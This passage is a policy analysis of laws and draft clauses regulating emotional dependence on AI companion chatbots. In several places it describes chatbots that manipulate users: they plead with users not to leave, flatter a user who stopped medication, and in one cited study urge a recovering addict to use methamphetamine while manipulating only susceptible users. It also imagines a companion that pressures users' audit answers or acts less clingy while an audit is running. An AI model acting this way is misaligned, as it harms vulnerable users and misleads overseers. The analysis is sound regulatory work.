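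California State Assembly's *SB 243* describes an earlier version of the bill that came closer to regulating compulsive use. That version included a duty to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Technology trade groups opposed the bill, and the final law has no such duty.

A federal bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in March 2026 relies on intent. According to Congress.wiki's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), it would stop companies from using features designed to create compulsive use when they know that the user is under 18. The FTC, state attorneys general and parents could enforce it. Like any rule based on intent, it would be weak against a company whose model learned during training to plead with users.

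### New York's list of outputs

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers general assistants as well as companion products, because it applies to any generative AI system that holds a conversation and provides "ongoing, adaptive responses". It exempts only internal business systems and those customer service, research or technical tools that can't respond on other topics.

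The law requires an operator to check users' ages beforehand, but not to do a risk assessment. The operator can't simply take a user's word that they are an adult, and it must give the children's version to anyone whose age it hasn't checked.

The list is worded as design features, but nine of its twelve items begin with the outputs that the feature generates. These include outputs that suggest the chatbot experiences human emotions, imply a personal relationship with the user, or are framed as personal opinions or emotional appeals. An official would enforce these items by reading transcripts. S9051B is therefore mostly a content rule worded as a design rule, and it does not contain the word "dependence".

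One item does depend on an effect. It prohibits features that are "deceptive as to minors" about the chatbot's mechanical nature, and an output counts as deceptive if it has the "capacity or tendency to deceive" even "credulous and unthinking minors". This low threshold protects the most impressionable children, but the effect is a false belief, and a teenager who knows exactly what a chatbot is can still be unable to give it up.

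The replies from the goodbye experiments best illustrate the law's weakness. "Please don't leave, I need you!" is an emotional appeal that suggests human feelings, so a chatbot can't send it to a minor. "I want to say one more thing" is probably allowed, although it was the more effective of the two. Another item covers outputs that "optimize user engagement", but only if they override the chatbot's safety guardrails. The attorney general could close the gap by adding to the list, because the law allows regulations against other features that simulate companionship.

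Changes during drafting moved the law further from regulating effects. The first version, also published by the New York State Senate, would have banned a chatbot from calling itself "I" or "me". It prohibited flattery only when the chatbot put it above the user's safety. Legislators sensibly dropped the pronoun ban, but they also removed the reference to safety, so any flattery is now a breach.

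The phrase "at any point" makes the list even stricter. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) cites a concern from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, that one unexpected output might make an operator liable. A model that flatters a child once in 10,000 replies would be very restrained by current standards, but it could still break this law every day.

Only the attorney general can sue. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order the company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. An earlier draft would have let individuals sue too, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Dropping that right was probably wise, because with a list this strict, any compliment to a teenager could have led to a lawsuit.

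### Reasonable measures in Washington and California

Washington's House Bill 2225, which takes effect in 2027, requires companion chatbot operators to take reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques. The bill describes these techniques by their effect, which is to cause the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. It also lists examples, including excessive praise meant to foster attachment, and simulated loneliness or guilt when the user wants to leave. Users and the attorney general can sue under the state's Consumer Protection Act.

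The general description lets a court apply the rule to techniques that legislators didn't think of. But it also treats prolonging a relationship as a problem even when the relationship does no harm. In practice, companies will probably train their chatbots to avoid the listed examples, and enforcement will probably focus on those examples too.

California's second law, SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, is the most elaborate of these texts. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, apparently from January 2027, but most of the new duties don't begin until July. If that reading is right, California will have neither set in force for six months.

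*SB 1119* (2026; full text on GovBuddy) requires an operator to assess the risk of "covered harm" to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. Covered harm includes severe and reasonably foreseeable emotional harm "to a reasonable child". This part of the law is about effects, but the reference to a reasonable child has the same drawback as the EU's average-consumer standard. An unusually lonely child may be most at risk, and a company could argue that a reasonable child would not have been harmed.

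The operator must then reasonably mitigate the risks it has identified and take reasonable measures to prevent 14 behaviours. These include discouraging children from taking breaks and encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. Default settings also limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes them. So an operator that identifies a risk of dependence has to act on it, but it doesn't have to bring dependence below any particular level.

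Legislators considered a stronger duty that the enacted law does not include. The bill's history on CalMatters (2026) includes a version that would have required operators to keep their chatbots from exposing minors to an "unreasonable risk" of covered harm. A regulator could have enforced this effect-based standard no matter how careful the company's paperwork was.

SB 1119 also borrows the "substantial effect" definition of a dark pattern from California's privacy law, but it bans dark patterns only in the interfaces for its own safety features and controls. A company that hid the parental controls could break this rule, but SB 1119 would cover a companion that begged a child to stay only if the begging counted as one of the 14 behaviours.

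In California, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress. The emotional effect on the child therefore matters most in private lawsuits, where it is hardest to prove.

### Colorado's draft rules

Colorado's chatbot law takes effect in January 2027, and the state's attorney general is still writing the detailed rules. The law covers any bot that simulates human conversation, apart from some business and other narrow uses. According to Tobey and colleagues, providers must use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages and have procedures for users who repeatedly show signs of a crisis.

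On 6 October 2026, the attorney general published interim draft rules implementing both the chatbot law and a separate law on automated decisions. The US Chamber of Commerce responded with a letter, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The Chamber objects that companies will see the final rules only shortly before they apply, and it wants companies to have at least twelve months to prepare. It also complains that the state has not estimated what compliance will cost.

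The attorney general's office has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw replies that the promise isn't binding and wants it written into the rules. Businesses have a fair complaint about the uncertainty, but codifying the promise would weaken the rule. If the state pursues only intentional violations, a rule that doesn't mention intent will require it in practice, and clingy behavior that a model learned in training without anyone planning it would be a low priority.

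The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay want stronger rules. EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let companies keep avoiding responsibility for harm. Her criticism, like much of the Chamber's letter, concerned automated decisions, such as those an employer or lender makes with software.

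The draft presumes that an automated output influenced a decision about a person if the output concerned that person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it matched the outcome. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation. A chatbot rule could similarly presume that a companion caused a heavy user's dependence, but the same objection would apply. The presumption is still defensible if the company can rebut it, because only the company has the logs and can run the experiments.

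### Whether federal law displaces the state laws

Congress does not appear to have passed a law that overrides the state chatbot laws. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, writes that Congress was "doing little to regulate AI" and that President Trump had warned states not to do so. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the department would have to persuade a court that the statute conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. The order also called for a proposed national law that would leave state child safety protections in place.

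Companies have only limited arguments against state rules under existing federal law. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act overrides inconsistent state rules on data from children under 13, which might matter for limits on a chatbot's memory. But a federal appeals court held in *Jones v. Google* (2023) that states may enforce rules consistent with the Act. A company could also argue that a state is regulating business beyond its borders. New York has tried to prevent that argument by exempting conversations with users physically outside the state.

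Several pending bills could change the position. eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* describes one from April 2026 and reports that a Senate committee advanced a separate bill on children's chatbots by 22 votes to 0. Two U.S. Senate bills, the *GUARD Act* (2026) and the *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), would respectively require age verification, and safety by design with independent audits. A House bill comes closest to regulating AI by its effect on users. According to Whitford (2026), it would require developers to regularly assess the risk that their products foster emotional dependence.

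For the states, the most important clause in any of these bills is the one on preemption, which determines whether federal law displaces theirs. Congress can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which doesn't. A ceiling that required only parental controls could override Washington's ban on manipulative engagement and leave nothing similar in its place. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) supports starting with parental controls because families want different things. That is a reasonable argument for offering the controls, but they don't help a child whose parents never open the settings.

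### Making the company prove the outcome

None of these texts sets a maximum level of dependence. Lauren Willis, an American law professor, proposed that kind of rule for consumer products in *Performance-Based Consumer Law* (2015). Under her proposal, the regulator specifies an outcome and the company decides how to achieve it. The company must regularly test its real customers to show that enough of them understand the product's main costs and risks, or use it in a way that suits their needs.

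Willis argues that companies are good at defeating rules about disclosure and design. In 2010, for instance, American banks had to start getting customers' consent before charging certain overdraft fees. The banks complied but marketed the overdraft service hard, and many of the customers the rule was supposed to protect, those who paid the most fees, agreed to it and kept paying. If the banks had instead needed to show that customers understood the fees, their marketing skill would have worked in the regulator's favour.

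A performance standard suits companion chatbots because a company can reword a forbidden plea in seconds. It also shifts the burden of proof from the FTC, which otherwise has to show that a practice injures people, to the company, which has to show that its results are acceptable. The main difficulty is that emotional dependence has no agreed diagnosis, whereas a test of understanding has correct answers.

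California has adopted a small part of this approach. By January 2028, and then every two years, operators that allow child users must test their safety features on representative samples of children and parents to make sure people can find and use them. But GovBuddy's text of SB 1119 contains no pass mark. A performance standard would add one, such as requiring 90% of the children tested to find the time limit within a minute.

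Similarly, the law's independent audits don't require the company to achieve a particular result. Auditors check whether it has adopted and followed policies, and they describe how it tested its precautions. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which probably excludes most dedicated companion apps.

### A clause for a companion app

A performance standard for adult users could read as follows:

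> (1) Every six months, the provider of a companion chatbot with at least 100,000 regular users must pay for an independent measurement of its dependence rate. A regular user is anyone who used the chatbot on ten or more days in any month of the previous six, including anyone who has since stopped. (2) The dependence rate is the share of regular users who report that, during those six months, they tried and failed to use the chatbot less, and that their use harmed their sleep, health, work, studies or relationships. (3) The regulator chooses the auditor and the dates. The auditor draws a random sample from the provider's records and contacts people outside the app. (4) The provider passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the rate is below 5%. (5) A provider that fails must change the product and repeat the measurement within 90 days. After a second failure, it may not accept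 new users until it passes.

The metric measures emotional dependence, defined as reliance that is hard to reduce and harms other parts of life. It doesn't count affection, long conversations or missing the chatbot, so a happy user who talks to it every evening would not affect the result.

The 5% threshold is a placeholder, because nobody has measured this rate across companion apps. A regulator should collect results for a year before choosing a figure. Otherwise it might set a limit that every app meets or one that forces them all to close.

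Using the confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the sample reasonably well, makes uncertainty count against the company. With 2,000 answers, the company passes if no more than 82 people (4.1%) meet the definition. With 500, the limit falls to 17 people (3.4%). The company therefore has a reason to pay for a large sample, whereas in an ordinary lawsuit it benefits when there is little evidence.

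The rate doesn't show that the chatbot caused the dependence. An app for recently bereaved people might have a high rate because its users were already struggling when they arrived. The clause could therefore allow a defence. A company that failed the test could randomly assign new users to its normal companion or a plainer one, and keep its design if the rate was no lower with the plainer one.

The regulator would have to set a minimum size for that experiment, because a company hoping to find no difference could run one too small to detect one. Detecting a fall in the dependence rate from 8% to 5% takes about 1,060 people per group at the usual standards of 5% significance and 80% power. That is manageable for an app with 100,000 regular users.

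### How a company could game the clause

The worst loophole is that the metric counts people as dependent only if they have tried to cut down, so a companion that persuades its users never to try would get an excellent score. The auditor could detect some of the missed dependence with a second test modelled on the study by Zhao and colleagues, paying a random group to stay off the app for a week and checking the logs to see who returned early. But the most dependent users may refuse to take part, so the auditor should also report how many people declined and how heavily they used the app.

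A company could also lower its rate by adding casual users. Suppose an app has 10,000 users who count as regular (fewer than the clause's minimum, to keep the arithmetic simple), and it fails because 8% of them are dependent. A free promotion then brings in 15,000 casual users who barely meet the ten-day requirement, and 1% of them become dependent. The rate falls to 3.8%, and with a sample of 2,000 the app would probably pass, although the number of dependent users has risen from 800 to 950. A separate limit for the heaviest tenth of users would make this much less effective.

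The chatbot might also influence users' survey answers. It could tell them that a survey was coming and that a bad result might mean losing the companion. Even without this, users who love their companion may answer "no" to protect it. Contacting people outside the app helps. So would an explicit ban on discussing the survey in conversations, and an auditor could check the logs for violations.

A company could also make its app less clingy when an audit was due, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an emissions test. The clause covers the previous six months partly for this reason. The auditor should also compare the versions of the model that users received before, during and after the measurement.

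Finally, a company could avoid the clause by dividing one app into several, each with just under 100,000 regular users, or by marketing its companion as a general assistant. The regulator could combine the user counts of all products under common ownership. It could also apply the clause to general assistants, counting only people who regularly use them for emotional support. Identifying those people would require the conversation classifiers that researchers already use, which make errors.

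In the United States, the ban on new users would probably face the same free speech challenge as other rules that depend on how listeners react. A legislature could start by requiring companies to measure the dependence rate and report it confidentially to the regulator, with no threshold. Companies would have less reason to cheat, and the results would help the legislature decide whether 5% was close to the right threshold.

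## Checking what the rule wrongly catches and what it misses

Even a well-chosen limit on dependence could end up applying to the wrong products. Over-inclusion means covering conduct that does no harm, and under-inclusion means missing conduct that does. Drafters can find many of these errors before a rule becomes law by trying its wording on products other than the one that prompted it:

1. Write down the harm the rule should prevent, without naming any feature or phrase.
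2. Collect products that differ widely, including some that people would be sorry to lose. Decide which should be lawful before applying the rule.
3. Apply the text literally, once as a prosecutor would and once as the company's lawyer would.
4. For each wrong result, estimate how many people it affects and how badly.
5. Change the wording and try every product again, because a change that fixes one result often spoils another.

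Deciding in advance is important because anyone who starts from the rule will be tempted to find its results reasonable.

### Five products and three rules

Suppose the harm is emotional dependence, and the drafter picks five imaginary products. One app answers every goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" or an offer to say one more thing. A warm companion app remembers the user's day, says it enjoyed the chat and wishes them goodnight. A general assistant flatters its users whatever they propose. A therapy chatbot guides people with depression through exercises and reminds them about the next one. The last is a story in which readers talk to the characters, and it makes many readers cry.

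The drafter tries an effect-based standard, a design rule and a content rule:

> A company may not offer a chatbot that is likely to keep users longer than they intended or make them rely on it emotionally.

> A chatbot may not use personal details from earlier conversations, or send a message except in reply to the user.

> A chatbot may not claim to have feelings or needs.

| Product | Should the law restrict it? | Effect-based standard | Design rule | Content rule |
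|---|---|---|---|---|
| App that pleads with users to stay | Yes | Covers it | Misses the plea, which is a reply | Covers "I need you", misses "one more thing" |
| Warm companion that lets users go | No | Probably covers it, because users come to rely on it | Covers it, because it remembers | Covers it, because it says it enjoyed the chat |
| Flattering general assistant | Yes, if the flattery endangers people | Probably misses it | Restricts its memory but not its flattery | Misses most flattery |
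| Therapy chatbot | No | Covers it, because patients rely on it | Covers it, because it remembers and sends reminders | Allows it |
| Interactive fiction | No | Covers it, because readers stay up late | Allows it | Covers it, because the characters have feelings |

All three rules do badly, but the effect-based standard is the easiest to repair. If it applied only to emotional dependence that harms other parts of the user's life, it would no longer cover the story or the therapy chatbot merely because people stayed up late or relied on them. It would cover the warm companion only if there was evidence of that harm. The design and content rules can't be fixed in the same way, because the features and sentences they prohibit appear in both good and bad products. However, the repaired standard would be much harder to enforce, because it is harder to prove that someone is dependent on a product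 than that they stayed up late using it.

The rule would still miss flattering assistants, which can be dangerous without making anyone dependent. According to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), one user told GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that they had stopped their medication and begun a spiritual awakening. It replied, "I am so proud of you." OpenAI rolled back part of the responsible update four days after releasing it.

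Fiction is also a problem under existing laws. New York's list for under-18s includes outputs that suggest the chatbot has human emotions, and the law has no exemption for stories. Read literally, the list could cover a character who tells a 17-year-old reader, "I'm frightened." California's SB 243 exempts characters in video games, but only if they can't discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm, so a game about a friend's depression would lose the exemption.

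### The veto of California's AB 1064

AB 1064, which Governor Newsom vetoed in October 2025, led to the best-documented dispute over whether a chatbot rule covers too much. The bill defined a companion chatbot as one that uses remembered information to keep the user engaged, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and sustains a dialogue on personal matters. The California Legislature's analysis accepted that this definition included general assistants that simulate a lasting relationship. The bill would have let children use such a chatbot only if it was not foreseeably capable of any of six kinds of behaviour, including putting validation of a child's beliefs ahead of "factual accuracy or the child's safety".

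A coalition led by the Computer and Communications Industry Association asked what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old who wants to know whether Santa is real. It also asked whether a chatbot must give a coldly accurate answer to a child whose sick parent may die. These are good test cases, but legislators could have resolved both by deleting "factual accuracy" and keeping "safety".

The coalition's example about food is harder to answer. Advice on healthy eating helps most teenagers but may reinforce an existing eating disorder, which the chatbot can't know about unless the teenager mentions it. Because the bill restricted chatbots based on what they were capable of doing, better training might not have been enough to make one lawful. Newsom's concern about an unintended total ban is most convincing here. A company unsure whether it complied would have risked penalties of $25,000 per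 violation, according to WIND's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*.

The opponents also said students would lose tutors and translation tools. That seems exaggerated, since a maths tutor that never asks about feelings would not meet the definition. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, replied that the bill would still have allowed educational tools, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). She was probably right about specialised tutors, but many students use general assistants for homework, and the bill could have covered those.

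By an advocacy group's count, technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against California's chatbot bills. Their examples therefore need careful checking, but the lobbying doesn't weaken the one about food. SB 1119, which Newsom signed the following year, required companies to take reasonable measures against harmful behaviours instead of making chatbots incapable of them. That wording makes a total ban less likely, but a company that has taken reasonable measures may not be liable if its chatbot still harms a child.

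### Tennessee's emotional support felony

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026) went much further. As introduced, it would have made knowingly training AI to "provide emotional support, including through open-ended conversations" a Class A felony, which carries at least 15 years in prison. PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony* counts eight prohibited training practices, including training AI to act as someone's companion. The bill defined AI as almost any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions.

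The wording would have treated the pleading app, the warm companion and the therapy chatbot alike, because it criminalised support or companionship itself, without requiring proof of harm. National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) argues that the bill would have criminalised core features of nearly every major chatbot. That seems right, since a general assistant that comforts someone after a bereavement is giving emotional support, and its developers usually train it to do so.

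The felony did not become law. Legislators replaced the bill's whole text with an instruction to a state commission to study AI and report by 31 January 2027, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1493*. The House passed that version 88 to 0, and the governor signed it on 22 May 2026. The extreme draft therefore led to a law with no protections, even against training that almost everyone objected to, such as training AI to encourage suicide.

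### A child's disclosure and the memory limit

The KIDS Act's memory limit could do more serious harm. By default, a chatbot could not use what a minor had said in earlier conversations. The Commission's reasons are that memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and can reinforce harmful patterns over time. But Roeingh gives the example of a child who discloses suicidal thoughts one evening. If the chatbot cannot use that conversation the next day, it may treat a worrying remark as small talk.

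The proposal includes an exception for this problem, allowing reuse where it is necessary for safety. The exception is sensible but hard to apply, because someone has to decide what is relevant to safety. If a teenager says that a friend can have her guitar, she may be giving away her possessions before a suicide attempt, or she may have switched to another instrument. A provider that saves only obvious warnings will lose this remark, but saving everything in case it matters later will build up the store of sensitive information that the Commission wants to prevent.

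Drafters could instead regulate which system uses the memory. They could let a separate safety system read a minor's conversations from the past month and send the chatbot only a warning, such as "this user may be at risk". The chatbot would then be unable to recall last night's talk and refer to it affectionately. The safety system would still make mistakes, but if it missed a remark, it could still compare that remark with the next one.

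Drafters should also weigh these costs against how little difference memory made to adults' attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

### When compliance causes grief

The way companies comply with a rule can also harm people. In February 2023 Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika, around the time of the Italian order against the app. Many users said their companion had become cold or seemed like a different person, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services. The following month Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before 1 February.

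Users reacted similarly when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, and so many objected that OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that was probably hundreds of thousands of people. Many of them had come to rely on the model whose flattery had forced the rollback in 2025, so a regulator who had ordered OpenAI to withdraw it for being too flattering would have caused much the same distress.

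Users' grief doesn't show that either product was good for them, since people also suffer when they give up cigarettes. But grief is still a harm, and it affects people who may already be isolated. Drafters should therefore test the remedy as well as the prohibition, by asking what happens to existing users when the rule takes effect.

Letting existing users keep the old version, as Luka did, avoids a sudden loss but leaves the most attached people with the version that worries the regulator. It might be better to require companies to give notice of changes, let users keep a copy of their conversations, and remove the companion's pleas to stay before changing its familiar manner. Regulators should also consider whether a company is exaggerating its users' grief, because it can conveniently use their devotion to argue against any change.

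### Exemptions for the most popular chatbots

Rules most often miss systems they should cover by exempting general assistants. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compares chatbot bills introduced in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho in early 2026. All resembled an Oregon law, but all except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service. That exemption could apply to Google's and Meta's chatbots, which are built into search and messaging.

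Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill but that Google was "consistent on what they want to see". NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that by September, some states had enacted laws whose wording would exempt most of the most popular chatbots.

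Some products should be exempt, since a bot that can only rebook a flight doesn't need a suicide protocol or reminders that it isn't human. But a drafter can base the exemption on what the bot is able to discuss. Whether a chatbot is part of another service doesn't affect whether people confide in it.

Many young people confide in general assistants. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) describes a survey of 1,009 British teenagers who used AI for companionship, 78% of whom said they used ChatGPT. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports that 14% of French 11- and 12-year-olds who use generative AI confide in it.

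Britain may make a similar mistake by concentrating on sex. The government plans to bar under-18s from "romantic companion" chatbots, and CMS reports that teenagers could keep using mainstream chatbots without their sexually explicit features. But only about 5% of the teenagers in McStay's survey used AI for romance or sex, and the most common reason for using it was to get advice. The government has also promised to restrict "similar intimate functionalities" on other chatbots but has not defined the phrase. McStay warns that a narrow definition will miss the general assistant a teenager confides in, and that a broad one would require legislators to define empathy.

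### Unknown children and unprotected adults

New York's list, California's SB 1119, Washington's rule on manipulative engagement and Article 14 of the KIDS Act all protect only minors. A company may escape a minors-only rule by not knowing which users are minors. Hawaii's bill, for example, required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty". Arizona's applied to "an account holder who is a minor", which would leave out a child using a free chatbot without an account. Bagchi objected that Hawaii's wording could instead push companies into age checks that invade everyone's privacy. Both criticisms of Hawaii's wording are fair, because a rule can't treat children differently unless someone finds out which users are children.

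Relying on parents to identify them would not solve the problem. In the survey Galissaire describes, 40% of the 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, but the figure based on parents' answers was 26%.

Adults can be at risk too. NPR describes a lawsuit against Google by the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida. They allege that he formed a relationship with Google's Gemini chatbot before killing himself in October 2025, and that Gemini encouraged him to commit mass violence. Google replied that AI models are not perfect and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline. No court has ruled on the allegations, but even if they are true, a minors-only law would not have applied to his conversations.

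Legislators have reasons to leave adults more freedom, including free speech law and the comfort many adults get from AI companions. But if the rule exempts adults completely, a girl who has talked to a restrained companion for two years could receive the pleading version on her 18th birthday, when she is already attached to the companion.

### Slow harms and pleasant ones

Dependence may develop after a test ends. Suppose nobody becomes dependent on a companion in the first three months, but half a percent of its original users do in each month after that. In a six-month trial, 1.5% would become dependent, which is below a 5% limit. After two years the figure would be 10.5%. A legislature could require the company to keep following its first users after approval, although by then the company would probably have changed the model several times.

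Legal thresholds can exclude slow harms as well. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, finds in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) that the AI Act's requirement of "significant harm" often excludes psychological harm. The Commission's guidelines say that such harm can count, so the difficulty may lie more in proving it than in the Act's wording. ITIF wants targeted safeguards for "documented harms", which would avoid most over-inclusion, but harms that take years to appear would be the last to be covered because they take longest to document.

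Users also like some harmful designs. OpenAI later said that A/B tests of the flattering GPT-4o update had suggested users liked it, while some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway. A regulator who looked only at user satisfaction would have approved the update too.

An average can mislead even if it measures the right thing. The California Legislature's analysis cites work by Williams and colleagues on chatbots trained to maximise simulated users' approval. In one exchange, a chatbot urged Pedro, a recovering addict, to take "a small hit" of methamphetamine to get through a week of work. The study also found that a chatbot could learn to manipulate the 2% of users who were susceptible while behaving properly with everyone else, so a trial that compared averages might find almost no effect. Regulators should therefore ask for results broken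 down by vulnerability, and test the chatbot with simulated users like Pedro.

### A screen that is wrong six times out of seven

Several rules require companies to detect users in trouble. China's, for example, requires an alert when a user shows signs of excessive dependence. Even a detector that seems accurate would raise many false alarms, because dependent users are rare.

A hypothetical app has 100,000 users, 1% of whom are dependent. Its detector flags 80% of dependent users (its sensitivity) and does not flag 95% of the others (its specificity). These figures are assumptions, and researchers have not established them for any real detector.

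| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Not dependent | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

Only 800 of the 5,750 flagged users, or 14%, are dependent. The detector also misses 200 dependent users. If only 0.15% of users were dependent, the same share that OpenAI estimated show signs of attachment, fewer than one in 40 flags would be correct.

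Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. An unnecessary reminder to take a break wastes a few seconds, so sending 4,950 of them may be justified to reach 800 people. Locking 4,950 people out of a product they enjoy would be much harder to defend, especially since some of them might be using it to cope with an illness.

A stricter cut-off would reduce false alarms but miss more dependent users. With 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the detector would flag 1,590 users, of whom 600 would be dependent, and miss 400 dependent users. A company could instead keep the original detector and ask the 5,750 people it flags to complete a second test. If that test were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the detector's, it would confirm about 890 people, of whom 640 (about 72%) would be dependent, but the number of missed users would rise to 360. In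 practice, the two tests would probably make some of the same mistakes, such as flagging people who are very affectionate but otherwise fine.

The detector is also less useful for comparing products than it seems. If dependence doubled to 2%, the share of users it flagged would rise only from 5.75% to 6.5%, because most flags are false alarms. A regulator can correct for that by subtracting the expected false alarms:

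estimated dependence rate = (share flagged − 0.05) ÷ 0.75

This gives 1% and 2% for the two cases, as it should. But suppose the detector's specificity is 94% and the regulator believes it is 95%. The detector would flag 6.74% of users, and the formula would give a dependence rate of 2.3% when the true rate is still 1%. A company could fail a legal limit because of a one-point error in the estimate of the detector's specificity. The regulator should therefore have clinicians interview a random sample of both flagged and unflagged users before relying on any such figure.

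### Reducing both kinds of error

Most changes to a rule reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Adding a second condition to an effect-based standard, for example, makes it harder to breach, so the rule wrongly catches fewer cases but misses more.

Requiring intent would excuse clinginess that a model learned in training without anyone intending it. It would also do little to protect fiction if intending to move people and keep them reading were enough for liability, because most authors intend both. Knowledge is a better condition. A company could be liable if it knew, or could have learned through reasonable testing, that a design was likely to make users dependent, so it could not avoid liability by refusing to test.

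Another condition is that the product obstructs people who are trying to leave. This separates the pleading app from the warm companion better than anything else in the comparison, and it fits what legislators seem to have in mind. According to Brinsa, the New York sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users cast them aside. But the condition misses anyone who never tries to leave. It also needs an exception for someone who has been talking about suicide and then writes "goodbye", because the chatbot should respond to that message.

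A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets a recognised standard. The FTC already approves such programmes under the federal law on children's online privacy. For chatbots, McStay recommends a standard that the engineering body IEEE published in June 2026. Its 29 recommendations cover subjects such as detecting early signs of dependency and steering distressed users towards human help. McStay chaired the group that wrote the standard, so he is not a neutral judge of it. A company could follow all 29 and still have thousands of dependent users, so the protection should lapse if the company's own data show a high dependence rate.

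Therapy chatbots have the strongest case for a safe harbour, because their makers can use clinical trials to show that the chatbots reduce symptoms. Nevada and Utah have separate laws for mental health chatbots. Utah's law gives suppliers a defence to some claims if they write, file and follow a safety policy. Meeting that requirement is easier than showing a benefit in a trial, but it is weaker evidence that the product helps users.

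Goutbeek proposes independent ratings of companion design, modelled on Euro NCAP, the programme that gives new cars safety scores after crash tests. Ratings make errors less harmful. If assessors wrongly give a harmless companion three stars instead of four, it loses some customers, whereas a mistaken ban shuts it down. But ratings would do little for people who are already attached to a companion, since they are unlikely to switch to an unfamiliar one with a better score.

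Legislators could also set different thresholds for adults and minors. They might allow a dependence rate of up to 5% among adults but only 1% among teenagers, on the view that teenagers are easier to harm. The lower limit would be difficult to apply because a few joking or mistaken answers could decide the result. With 2,000 answers, a company would pass only if no more than 11 teenagers met the definition. It may be better to keep one measure for everyone and vary the consequence. For example, a rate of 3% could lead to a warning for an adult product and a compulsory redesign for one aimed at teenagers.

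The most promising combination is a short blacklist beside a general clause, which is how the EU's 2005 directive deals with unfair selling. The blacklist contains practices that almost never do any good, and officials can enforce it without measuring anything. The general clause covers everything else but requires proof. For chatbots, the two parts might read:

> (1) Once a user says they are leaving, a chatbot may not try to prolong the conversation, except to respond to a sign of danger. (2) A company may not operate a chatbot in a way that is likely to make appreciably more users emotionally dependent than a practical alternative would, if the company knows this or could have learned it through reasonable testing.

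The pleading app breaches the first part as soon as it answers a goodbye with either of its lines. The other four products do not, unless a character in the story refuses to let the reader go. To avoid catching the story, the drafter might exempt works that readers can close at any point. The warm companion is lawful until evidence shows that it makes more people dependent than a practical alternative would. The same test applies to the therapy chatbot, but a version that made fewer people dependent by treating them less effectively would hardly count as a practical alternative.

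The flattering assistant passes both parts of the rule if it lets users leave and nobody becomes dependent on it. Widening the definition of dependence to include bad advice would bring back the errors the drafter has just removed. The legislature would do better to write a separate safety rule requiring companies to test how an assistant responds when someone says they have stopped taking their medication.
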